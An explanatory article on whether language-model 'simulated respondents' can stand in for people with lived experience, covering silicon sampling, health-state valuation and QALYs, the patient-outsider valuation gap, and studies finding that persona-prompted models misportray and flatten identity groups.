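# Language-model-simulated respondents as stand-ins for people with lived experience

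## Simulated respondents and the gap between patients' and outsiders' judgments

A simulated respondent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) instructed to answer questions as a specified person or kind of person. Researchers and companies survey simulated respondents in place of people, mostly because they cost little and answer immediately. Some of the people they replace have an illness, a disability or a social position that shapes their answers, and a model has no such experience.

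A health economist could instruct a model to answer as a blind 45-year-old woman and ask how many of her next ten years she would give up to be able to see. The reply might be three. The economist could then repeat the question with descriptions of a few hundred other blind people and average the replies. The result would have the same form as the figures health services use to decide which treatments to fund.

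A real blind woman of 45 might also say three, or she might say none. But official figures of this kind seldom come from people like her. They come mostly from members of the public whom an interviewer asks to imagine the condition, a practice that long predates language models. *Leber hereditary optic neuropathy*, a 2025 study of an inherited disease that destroys sight, obtained its figures this way. In that study, 362 members of the British and Irish public read descriptions of the disease and rated each as if they were living with it, and 120 of them then took part in an interview about trading years of life.

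Lived experience is what a person knows about a condition or social position from living in it. Insiders are people who have the condition or identity in question, and everyone else is an outsider. Outside imagination is an outsider's judgment about life with a condition, reached by imagining it. The public in the eye-disease study supplied outside imagination, and the researchers presented it as such. The economist's figure is harder to classify because it comes with a description of a blind woman, but no blind woman gave it.

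### How silicon sampling works

Silicon sampling means collecting survey or preference data from many simulated respondents instead of a human sample. A language model writes each respondent's answers by repeatedly assigning a probability to every word fragment that could come next, based on the text so far, then picking one and adding it to the text. Training on an enormous body of writing sets these probabilities, so the model continues a sentence roughly as the people who write such sentences would. Developers then use example answers and ratings of the model's replies to tune it to follow instructions and avoid giving offence. This tuning can also change how the model writes about groups of people.

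*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and used a simple example to show why it might work. A model gives "home" a higher probability than "bananas" after the words "Can you come", but a lower one after "Can you eat". A persona prompt, the text that tells the model whom to answer as, works the same way. It puts words before the question that make some answers more likely and others less likely.

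Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, carried out the whole procedure with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their target population was the adult residents of Singapore, represented by 2,012 people who had answered the World Values Survey. They gave the model each person's persona in turn, with an introduction adapted from the survey interviewers' script. They then asked it eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether various kinds of conduct are ever justifiable. A model picks its words partly by chance and can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they drew 30 sets of answers per person, or 60,360 in all. Finally, they aggregated these answers and compared their averages, spread and associations with those of the real ones.

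Most researchers ask the model one question at a time and reset it in between, so that no answer can influence the next. Lam and colleagues found this method in 66 of the 75 preprints they examined. When they put the entire questionnaire in a single prompt, the run took about 50 hours of computing instead of 335, cost roughly $300 instead of $600, and matched the Singaporean respondents' answers at least as well. With either method, the simulated averages were moderately close to the human ones, but the simulated answers varied too little, and the pattern of which opinions went together bore little resemblance to the pattern among real respondents.

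Basing the personas on a real survey does one specific job. Write V for an answer and B for a person's background. The average answer in a population is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

that is, how people of each background answer, weighted by how common the background is. A model with no persona supplies its own weights, and these reflect whoever wrote its training text. Suppose 80 percent of that text comes from a group in which 30 percent vote Republican, and 20 percent from a group in which 60 percent do. The model's unprompted figure would be 36 percent. If the two groups are in fact equally large, the right figure is 45 percent, and a researcher who draws half the personas from each group recovers it.

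The correction changes only the weights. If the model is wrong about P(V | B) (how people of a given background answer), then even ten thousand well-chosen personas will precisely reproduce the error. In the case of the blind woman, the economist wants to know only P(V | B).

### Algorithmic fidelity and its tests

Argyle and colleagues defined algorithmic fidelity, the property a model needs here, as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context within the model mirror those within particular human groups. They proposed four tests of it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's responses from human ones (the "social science Turing test"). Readers should be able to infer from a response who is supposed to have given it (backward continuity). The response should follow naturally from the persona prompt in form, tone and content (forward continuity).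 The responses as a whole should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as human data (pattern correspondence). They set no numerical thresholds but asked for repeated support across measures and groups.

Their evidence came from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and from American politics. In the first study, the model took the role of each participant in an earlier survey and listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Then 2,873 people recruited online judged a mixture of human and simulated lists. They judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of the simulated lists to be human-written. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of the simulated lists, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The simulated lists cost $29 to produce.

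In their second study, Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They gave the model up to ten facts about each participant, including party, ideology, race and church attendance, and recorded the probability it assigned to a vote for each candidate. For 2016, the model's average probability of a Trump vote was 0.432, compared with a reported share of 0.477 among participants. Across individual participants, simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. In a third study, the model predicted one survey answer from a participant's eleven others. The strength of association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human figure by 0.026 on average.

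These are good results, but they transfer poorly to the blind woman. The correlation between simulated and real votes was 0.99 or higher among strong partisans, but among people who leaned to neither party it was 0.31, 0.41 and, in 2020, 0.02. Argyle and colleagues rightly point out that such voters are hard for anyone to predict. They are also the voters whose persona prompts don't already contain the answer. Knowing that someone is a strong Republican is more or less enough to predict their vote, but knowing that someone is blind helps little in predicting how many years of life they would trade, so the model has to rely on what people in general have written about blindness.

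The first two tests are also weak for this purpose because the judges need not belong to the group. A sighted novelist could invent a blind narrator who convinces sighted readers but strikes blind readers as false, and that narrator would pass both tests with sighted judges. Later experiments found that simulated members of several groups do resemble outsiders' imitations of those groups. Only pattern correspondence requires a comparison with what members of the group said, which is possible only where such data exist. Argyle and colleagues nonetheless hoped that, once a model had shown fidelity in some domain, other researchers could use it there before collecting human data or when no such data were available.

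The method has spread beyond voting. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* lists psychology, political polling, economics, software engineering and market research among the fields where it has been tried, with mixed results. The consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive ran one of the larger commercial tests, described in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). Their simulated shoppers wrote a free-text reaction to a product idea, and software turned the text into a rating by measuring its similarity to a set of reference statements. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the simulated shoppers ranked the products about 90 percent as reliably as a repeat survey of people would.

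Opinions about toothpaste are presumably easier to simulate than opinions about one's own disability, but even simulations of ordinary attitudes are unevenly accurate. In simulations of the European Social Survey, according to *Answering the persona, not the person*, adding a country to the persona raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, with wide variation between questions. Persona labels therefore carry information, but not dependably. Results also vary with the researcher's choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tests four of these choices: the model, the amount of randomness, the amount of demographic detail in the persona, and the method of obtaining an answer on a scale.

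### Health-state values and who supplies them

Health economists use a standard form of the economist's question about giving up years. A health-state value is a number for how good a state of health is, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Multiplying the value by the years a person spends in that state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health services use to compare treatments for different conditions.

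The time trade-off is a common way to obtain the number. An interviewer offers a choice between ten years in the state, followed by death, and a shorter time t in full health. The interviewer adjusts t until the respondent has no preference, and the value is t divided by 10, as *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* sets out for a disease that blisters the skin. Someone who finds ten years of blindness as good as seven years in full health has given blindness a value of 0.7.

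*Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* describes a variant for respondents who would rather die at once than spend ten years in a health state. The interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten years in that state. If the respondent finds this whole life as good as t years in full health, then 10 + 10v = t, where v is the value of the state. If t is 5, v is −0.5, which means the respondent considers the state worse than being dead.

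Errors in these values can hurt people whether the values are too high or too low. Suppose outsiders rate life with blindness at 0.7 and blind people rate it at 0.9. A treatment that restores sight for twenty years yields 6 QALYs by outsiders' values but only 2 by blind people's, so using outsiders' values favors the treatment. A drug that keeps a blind person alive for ten more years yields 7 QALYs by outsiders' values and 9 by blind people's, so using outsiders' values counts against the drug. Calling outsiders' pessimism generous, or an overly optimistic simulation respectful, therefore doesn't correct the error.

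Britain has just updated its official values for the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression), each at five levels of severity, giving 3,125 possible states. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from the professional society for health economics, reports that researchers interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults in 2023 and asked each to value ten states by time trade-off. They then used a statistical model to estimate values for the remaining states. The worst state, with extreme problems on every dimension, has a value of −0.567.

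When a company tests a drug, patients describe their own health by completing the questionnaire, and the public's value set is then used to turn their answers into a number. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, requires valuation studies to reflect the general population, though it also had patients help shape the design of the new study. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body.

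The switch affects real patients. NICE's *Modular update* (2026), an equality assessment, drew on a re-analysis of 39 past funding decisions. With the new values, all 17 cancer decisions came out more favorable to the drug. All 11 decisions about drugs that relieve non-cancer conditions, including migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis, without lengthening life came out less favorable. NICE acknowledged that the change was likely to have a disproportionate adverse impact on some disabled people. The re-analysis covered the same drugs and used the same patients' descriptions of their health, but the public's valuation of the described states had changed, as had the methods for collecting it.

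Valuing health states is hard for the public, too. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, observe that respondents have very little time to imagine states they have probably never been in, working from abstract descriptions. Some simplify the task by considering only part of the description. In the researchers' view, respondents construct their preferences during the task rather than recalling ones they already hold.

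### How far patients and outsiders disagree

Patients often rate their own state higher than outsiders do. In 1978 Sackett and Torrance found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named the wider phenomenon in *The disability paradox*. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outside observers would think such a life undesirable. They attributed both good and poor quality of life to whether people had found a balance of body, mind and spirit and kept up harmonious relationships.

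Others doubt that there is a paradox. According to *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, Koch suggested that social support, money, outlook and ways of coping could explain the high ratings. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS who use a feeding tube, proposes that when people rate their quality of life, they name the good things they still experience, without weighing these against the bad or comparing their life with the one before. If so, some of the disagreement arises because insiders and outsiders are answering different questions.

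Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to avoid such doubts about ratings of a whole life by measuring mood as it occurred. They recruited 49 patients who spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and 49 healthy people matched by age, sex, race and education. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random moments, usually once in each 90-minute period of the day, and participants rated how they had felt just before the beep, from 2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant).

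The patients' mood averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Then the healthy participants read a description of a dialysis patient's life, imagined having lived it for at least a year, and estimated what their mood would be. Their estimates averaged −0.38, which is below neutral. Patients who read the same description estimated 0.63, close to their measured mood, so the description was not misleading.

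Riis and colleagues also asked the patients how they would feel if their kidneys had never failed. The patients' estimate was 1.16, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. Living with dialysis had taught the patients what life with it was like, but they overestimated how good their mood would have been without it. One limitation is that only 35 percent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, although those who refused reported a similar usual mood (0.74). Another is that mood is only part of what people value. Someone can be cheerful most of the day and still be willing to give up years of life for a working kidney.

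Two meta-analyses of health-state values reached opposite conclusions. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, pooled 78 estimates from 33 articles. They found average differences of about 0.01 or less, whether patients valued their own health or a description of someone else's, and concluded that health services could use either group's values. Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, reports a later analysis of 30 studies, conducted with Stiggelbout, which found that patients gave higher values by a fifth of a standard deviation. With the time trade-off, the difference was 0.05, equivalent to half a year out of ten.

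The small average Peeters found combines two kinds of study. By time trade-off, patients' and others' values differed by 0.02 when both groups valued the same written description, and by 0.24, or nearly two and a half years in ten, when patients valued their own health. The larger number comes from only three comparisons, and the contrast between the two kinds of study was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Peeters attributes the disagreement with Dolders and colleagues partly to ten newer studies and partly to their having counted several results from the same respondents as independent.

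Neither analysis establishes the size of the gap. It appears small on average when both groups judge the same description, but it may be several times larger when patients judge their own lives. The second comparison is the relevant one for simulation, because researchers using persona prompts ask the model about "your" life as, for example, a blind woman.

*Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* also notes that the size and direction of the gap differ between, for example, mental and physical health. Patients may rank problems differently from the public, too. In *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?*, 1,700 people with rheumatism or diabetes in Germany and Spain gave more importance than the public to mobility, self-care or usual activities. In these cases, adding a constant to outsiders' values would not correctly reproduce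 patients' values.

### Why outsiders misjudge

Psychologists have offered several explanations for the gap, and only some of them imply that it reflects a mistake. One is the focusing illusion. A sighted person who imagines blindness thinks of what they would lose, such as driving and seeing faces, and forgets how much of an ordinary day would stay the same. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* includes it among the likely causes, though Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found it less plausible.

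Riis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to adaptation. People get used to a condition over months and years, but those who imagine it tend to picture the first weeks. All the dialysis patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, and the average was more than three years, so the healthy participants may have been roughly right about an early period that the patients were already past. The patients also overestimated how happy they would have been in good health, which fits this explanation because they too may have imagined the change rather than the settled state that follows it.

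The two groups may instead use the scale differently. If illness has lowered patients' standards, a patient might call "very pleasant" what a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant", and part of the gap would come from how the groups use words. Riis and colleagues could not rule this out but doubted it, because in their other work the gap grew when the points on the scale were clearly defined, and this explanation predicts that it should shrink. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* also concludes that differences in how people use the scale cannot be the main cause.

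Part of the error may come from how healthy people see their own lives. The healthy participants in the dialysis study remembered their week as worse than it was (0.60, against the measured 0.83), while the patients remembered theirs accurately. Peeters adds that people may value a state more highly once it is their own, much as owners ask more for a mug than buyers will pay. This could be seen as a bias in patients or as knowledge that outsiders lack.

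### Whose values should count

Most countries rely on outsiders' judgments, even though outsiders misjudge dialysis so badly. Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, set out the usual defence, which is more about fairness than accuracy: taxpayers finance the health service, so everyone should have a say in how it spends the money. Some also object to using patients' values because patients have an interest in the outcome. Agencies in Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands and England recommend the public's values. Others argue that most of the public cannot properly grasp life in impaired health. Sweden's agency for pharmaceutical benefits takes this view and recommends values from people who are in the condition.

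The Swedish position is easiest to defend if patients differ from others only in knowing more. Elliott and Tsuchiya tested this. They reasoned that if experience only informs people, someone with depression should value depression differently from others but value pain the same. They used data from 802 members of a British internet panel who had chosen between pairs of described lives, and compared those who reported severe or extreme problems with similar people who did not. Respondents with serious anxiety or depression valued anxiety and depression much as others did, but treated any problem with pain as a greater loss than others did.

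Elliott and Tsuchiya take this as a sign that people with serious health problems have different opinions as well as better information. If so, using only their values would favour some citizens' preferences over others', which would need a stronger defence than expertise. One weakness in this inference, which Elliott and Tsuchiya partly concede, is that their matching did not allow for the chance that respondents with serious anxiety or depression also had more problems of other kinds. If many were in pain, they may have known something about pain from experience.

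Each argument gives weight to a valuation because of who made it, whether a citizen with a share in the budget or a person living in the health state. A model that answers as a 45-year-old blind woman is neither, but its valuation could still be useful to someone who wants insiders' values if it agrees with what blind women say about their own lives. Only a comparison with their answers can show whether it does.

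## Misportrayal: simulated group members who sound like outsiders

Simulated answers misportray a group when they are closer to outsiders' imitations of its members than to the members' own answers. To detect this, a researcher needs answers to the same question from members, from outsiders who answer as they imagine a member would, and from the model.

The dialysis study by Riis and colleagues can illustrate how misportrayal differs from plain inaccuracy. Patients' mood averaged 0.70, while healthy people who imagined being on dialysis estimated it at −0.38. If simulated patients averaged −0.20, that would be misportrayal, because their average would be 0.90 away from the patients' and only 0.18 away from the outsiders' estimate. An average of 1.50 would be wrong by almost as much (0.80), but it would be a different kind of error because it is even further from the outsiders' estimate.

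Misportrayal can be flattering, for example if a model repeated a sighted person's assumption that blind people are unusually brave. Misportrayal also differs from flattening, in which simulated answers vary less within a group than real members' answers do. A model could get a group's average right and still flatten the group, or give varied answers that all sound like an outsider's.

### An experiment with insiders, outsiders and models

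The main evidence comes from *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024). The study recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies. It covered 16 identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, 100 insiders answered for themselves and 100 outsiders imitated an insider. The study is unusual in including these imitations, which make it possible to test whether the model is wrong in the same way as outsiders. Comparing simulated answers only with insiders' answers would show that the model is wrong, but not whether its errors resemble those of outsiders.

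The researchers then drew 100 answers per identity and question from each of four models available in mid-2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. The last is an open model whose developers had removed moralizing examples from its tuning data. The researchers used a one-sentence persona prompt to instruct each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, a person with impaired vision living in America.

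The researchers tested for misportrayal with three types of question. The first asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. The second asked for opinions on political topics. For each set of identities, the researchers picked the two topics that showed the largest differences in an earlier national survey. For disability, these were immigration and climate change. The third type was annotation, the routine labelling work that researchers often hand to models. Respondents explained whether they found a message toxic, or reworded a complaint in a positive way. All respondents answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

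Judging which human answers a simulated answer is closer to requires a measure of distance between texts. The simplest one in the study is the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the different words in two texts that appear in only one of them. Suppose a simulated blind person writes "darkness shapes my whole day", an outsider writes "darkness shapes my whole life", and a blind person writes "buses ruin my whole day". The simulated answer and the outsider's contain six different words, two of which appear in only one answer, so their distance is 2/6 = 0.33. The simulated answer and the blind person's contain seven, four of which appear in only one answer, so their distance is 4/7 = 0.57. The simulated answer is therefore closer to the outsider's. The actual measure also counted pairs of adjacent words, and the researchers first deleted phrases such as "as a woman" so that these labels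 would not determine the result.

A second kind of distance compares meanings. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and then measures how far apart two lists are. For both kinds of distance, Wang and colleagues calculated a simulated answer's average distance to all the human answers in a set and its distance to the closest one. The two measures can give different results. If a simulated answer is 0.2 and 0.9 away from two outsiders' answers and 0.5 away from each of two insiders' answers, it is nearer to the insiders on average (0.50 against 0.55), but the closest answer is an outsider's.

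For the last two measures, each answer was also rated on a five-point scale, such as how hard it made life in the group sound. People rated their own answers, and GPT-3.5 rated the models'. One measure compared average ratings. The other, the Wasserstein distance, compared whole distributions by how far the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. If all the simulated answers and all the outsiders' answers are rated 4, while half the insiders' are rated 3 and half 5, the averages are identical, but the simulated answers have a Wasserstein distance of 0 from the outsiders' and 1 from the insiders'. On this measure, a model can appear to misportray a group merely because it has flattened it, which is one reason to use several measures.

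### Which groups the models misportrayed

Each question had 24 comparisons per group, one for each combination of six measures and four models. On the question about what life in the group is like, simulated people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders than to insiders in 18 of the 24 comparisons, simulated non-binary people in 16, and simulated White people in 23. If the models had been equally close to both, chance would have produced about one such result per group.

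With two political questions per group, there were 48 comparisons for each group. The simulated answers were closer to outsiders' answers than to insiders' in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for members of Generation Z (then aged 18 to 26), 26 for women and only 15 for White people. In the rest, they were closer to insiders' answers or not clearly closer to either.

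The counts show how consistently the models' answers leaned towards those of outsiders, but not how far, and all six measures use the same answers. Still, the pattern is easy to recognize in the text. Asked about immigration, one simulated person with impaired vision began by conceding that they could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", although few sighted people have observed them either.

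The result for White people shows that misportrayal also affects groups that are not marginalized. Wang and colleagues suggest that it affects groups whose identity outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans seldom remark on being White, but other people remark on it. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are relatively small groups that others often discuss. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

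Misportrayal did not appear in the annotation tasks. Identity made little difference to how people or models judged a message, so there was hardly any difference between insiders' and outsiders' answers for a model to get wrong. This result offers little reassurance about asking how many years of life a blind woman would trade for sight, because that question is much more like asking what blindness is like than like labelling a message.

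### Too little variety, and identity as an explanation

The same experiment found flattening, meaning that the simulated answers varied less than the insiders' did. This held for all four models, on all the questions and nearly all of the four measures of diversity. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three points of the five-point scale. Simulated non-binary people often described the difficulty of having others ignore their pronouns, while real non-binary people also wrote about using two sets of pronouns, or about disputes over who counts as non-binary.

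A researcher can try to fix this by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model pick less probable words more often. Wang and colleagues tried 1.2 and 1.4 with GPT-4 instead of the usual 1.0. At 1.4 the model wrote gibberish, and its answers contained more unusual words than the human ones but were still less diverse on the other three measures. Random word choice evidently does not supply the differences in experience that make people's answers vary.

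Essentializing means treating an identity as a fixed trait that determines what a person thinks. Wang and colleagues argue that a persona prompt with only a demographic label invites this, because it gives the model no other information about the person. GPT-4 opened some answers as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and some as a White man with "Hey buddy". Pollsters can break down results by race and sex without implying that either determines anyone's opinion, because real respondents' answers also reflect the rest of their lives, which a model has to infer from the label.

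Some researchers assign identities to models only to get a wider range of ideas, such as when testing a product. The experiment suggests that demographic labels are unnecessary for this purpose. Wang and colleagues asked four models three questions, including one about the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities, and compared how varied the answers were under different prompts. For every model, some prompt without race, gender, age or disability produced answers at least as varied as any prompt with them. Short descriptions of random people's pets and favorite meals usually produced the most variety, partly because those details appeared in the answers. Star signs and Myers-Briggs personality types worked well with Wizard Vicuna.

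Language models can also essentialize people outside simulation. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) examines how six models respond to people who describe distress or suicidal thoughts. When the writer disclosed a marginalized identity in an otherwise unchanged account, several models were more likely to attribute the distress to adversity connected with that identity. Their replies were often warm and supportive in other respects. If a model makes this assumption about someone who has described their own troubles, it seems likely to do so when it also has to invent the troubles.

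### Why a label might produce an outsider's view

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to models' training data. Online text rarely states its author's identity, so a model has little opportunity to learn how blind people write about immigration. But the word "blind" often appears in text about blind people, much of it written by sighted people. A persona prompt containing the word therefore leads the model to draw on text about blind people rather than text by them, though each of these three steps could be wrong.

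Names are a partial exception to the first step, that text seldom reveals its author's identity. Authors often sign what they write, and some names suggest race and gender. If the explanation is right, a model told that it is Darnell Pierre should sound more like a Black man than one told that it is a Black man. Wang and colleagues tested eight names, two for each combination of Black or White and man or woman. On the questions about life in the group and about politics, names often brought the models' answers as Black men and women closer to insiders' answers. They did not close the gap, and there were exceptions, such as Llama-2's answers as Black men. Names helped less for White men and women.

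This fits the explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. A name may be a weaker cue for race than a label, so the model writes less about race, as most people do. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the simpler account in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They compared ways of writing persona prompts on five newer open models and found that surnames with titles, such as "Ms. Garcia", led to fewer stereotyped words than labels such as "a Hispanic woman". If names also gave the model access to what group members think, its survey answers should have moved closer to theirs. But in the model that matched human opinions best, the average distance from the group's real answers was 0.14 with either a name or a plain label (random answers would score 0.25).

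Names are also unreliable. Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to belong to residents of France. Names are no help in simulating blind people, the group of most interest here, because no name indicates that someone is blind.

The second step, that labels appear mostly in outsiders' text, is an assumption. Wang and colleagues did not count who uses the labels, and claimed only that outsiders are at least as likely as insiders to use them. Insiders do use them in some places. For *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) collected 867 comments from a Reddit thread in which people named a stereotype that was true of them, typically by writing "I am" followed by a label and a habit. Online patient support groups presumably contain much similar writing.

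Another result from Lutz and colleagues suggests that it matters who appears to be using the label. When they presented the persona as an interview, in which an interviewer asked about gender and race and the respondent answered with the labels, the distance between simulated and real opinions fell from 0.14 to 0.12. The labels were just as explicit, but the simulated group member was now applying them to themselves. The improvement is small and could have other causes, but we would expect it if the model had learned different things from insiders' and outsiders' use of the labels.

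Evidence is mixed on the third step, that a label makes the model reproduce talk about the group. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, changing the label changed the models' answers, and simulated groups differed from each other more than outsiders' imitations of those groups did. However, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a model's entire demographic identity moved its survey answers by less than 2 percent of their error, with race having the weakest effect. If a label barely changes the answers, it cannot be making the model reproduce much of what either insiders or outsiders say. Labels may well affect the paragraphs a model writes more than the survey options it chooses.

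Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, chose questions on which insiders and outsiders should differ. They call a simulation shallow if the model answers as outsiders think a group member would, and deep if it answers as a member would. In one test, simulated Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as honesty and intelligence. Among real people, Democrats rated their own party 1.63 points higher than Republicans rated it. Simulated partisans built from a list of demographic labels produced a gap of only 0.05 to 0.69, depending on the model. The gap rose to 0.70 to 1.26 when they were built from long, invented life stories in interview form.

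Kang and colleagues treat the poor results with labels as a sign of shallow simulation. The labels made the gap too small, whereas an outsider's imitation would probably have made it too large, because partisans tend to overestimate how hostile the other side is. These simulated partisans were bland, which is a different failure from sounding like outsiders, but the two are easy to confuse without a set of human imitations for comparison.

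Simulated answers could also resemble outsiders' imitations because both are produced under an instruction to imitate, regardless of who wrote the training text. An outsider told to imitate a blind person is being prompted to bring up blindness, and so is a model given a similar instruction. A blind person who answers a question about immigration has no role to perform and may simply talk about immigration. Researchers could test this explanation by asking blind people to answer explicitly "as a blind person". If their answers moved towards the models', the instruction would be at least partly responsible.

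### How much the experiment can support

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between insiders' and outsiders' answers in many cases, so it matters less which of the two a model resembles in those cases. The differences were clearer for Black people and Black women, but the models did not consistently misportray either group. The experiment therefore does not show that models resemble outsiders wherever insiders and outsiders differ most. Wang and colleagues also did not ask anyone to value a state of health.

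All the participants came from one American online panel, and the insiders and outsiders differed in more than the identity in question. Of the 100 non-binary insiders, 81 were under 35, compared with 49 of the 100 people who imitated them. Some of what looks like an outsider's voice in the simulated answers could therefore be an older person's voice. The label for impaired vision covers blind, low-vision and colorblind people, so a model may write as though the person were blind when many of the insiders were only colorblind. Outsiders would probably make the same mistake, but it would be weak evidence of how well the model imitates blind people.

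A more awkward problem is that some participants probably used a chatbot to write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and estimated how many a language model had written:

| Group | Insiders' answers | Outsiders' imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 8 |
| Non-binary people | 2 | 6 |
| Men | 5 | 0 |
| Millennials | 7 | 4 |

Chatbot-written imitations would make outsiders look more like models, and chatbot-written answers from insiders would have the opposite effect. Women and non-binary people, whose imitators seem to have used chatbots more, are among the misportrayed groups, while men and Millennials are not. A few chatbot answers in 100 are unlikely to explain the whole result, but they could greatly affect measures that use only the closest human answer. The researchers found no reliable way to filter out these answers and did not estimate how common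 they were for people with impaired vision or White people.

Prompt wording seems to be a smaller concern. Wang and colleagues tried four wordings with one identity and one question, including two that reminded the model that being a Black woman is only part of a person's identity. Answers overlapped heavily across the wordings for every model except GPT-3.5.

### Tests on newer models

The four models date from 2023, and today's are far more capable. Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would have the same faults as long as developers trained them on the same kind of text in the same way. Nobody appears to have tested this by repeating the study with free-text answers from insiders, outsiders and a current model. Later studies mostly compare simulated people with insiders alone or with each other, which can show that a portrayal is a caricature but not that it resembles the way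 outsiders portray the group.

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, collected self-descriptions from 126 Americans and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same six questions as 1,512 invented people. They looked for marked words, which are words that appear significantly more often in text about one group than in text about a reference group, here White people. The test compares the logarithm of a word's odds in the two sets of text and divides the difference by its standard error. If "heritage" made up 50 of 1,000 words in one set and 5 of 1,000 in the other, the difference would be 2.35, or about five standard errors, where anything above 1.96 counts as marked. (The full method also adjusts for how common the word is overall.)

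Simulated Hispanic people's marked words included "abuela", "salsa" and "heritage", while those of real Hispanic participants included "technical", "learning" and "god". Race dominated the simulated descriptions even when the prompt also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. They were also more cheerful. On a scale from −1 to 1, one program scored the sentiment of simulated Hispanic people's answers at 0.81 and that of real participants' answers at 0.48. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) examines a similar tendency in posts that models write as disabled people.

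The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models' prompts began with something like "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", while the people read only that the study was about how individuals express their identities. People might have mentioned race more if their question had included it. But researchers who use simulated respondents write prompts like the ones given to the models, so the extra mentions of race would appear in their data whatever the cause.

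Lutz and colleagues also counted marked words in self-descriptions by simulated members of 15 groups. Those by simulated non-binary people had the most marked words and the least variety, with "gender" and "identity" among the most common. When simulating Hispanic people, the models sometimes switched to Spanish although the whole prompt was in English. One model did so in 98.8 percent of answers to prompts of the form "Think of a Hispanic woman", but never when the prompt used a name. Larger models did not do better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B produced the most marked words, and the much smaller OLMo-2-7B performed best. *Unequal Voices* (2025) examines a related problem in stories, in which narrow portrayals limit queer characters to topics connected with their identity while other characters get the full range of human experience.

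Sommerauer and colleagues used their Reddit comments as a human baseline for how concrete the models' writing was. Psychologists have found that people describe behavior more abstractly when it fits a stereotype ("he is punctual") than when it does not ("he arrived at ten past nine"). Six open models wrote short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, first as an ordinary assistant and then as 11 personas, including a socialist and a Baby Boomer. On a concreteness scale from 1 to 5, the Reddit comments averaged 3.35, while the assistant texts averaged 3.06 for the Llama models and 2.92 for the Qwen models. Adopting a persona barely changed these scores. The texts were about equally abstract whether or not the behavior fitted the stereotype. The personas changed the wording but did not add a distinct point of view. However, a joking Reddit thread is an imperfect baseline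 for a model's descriptions of strangers.

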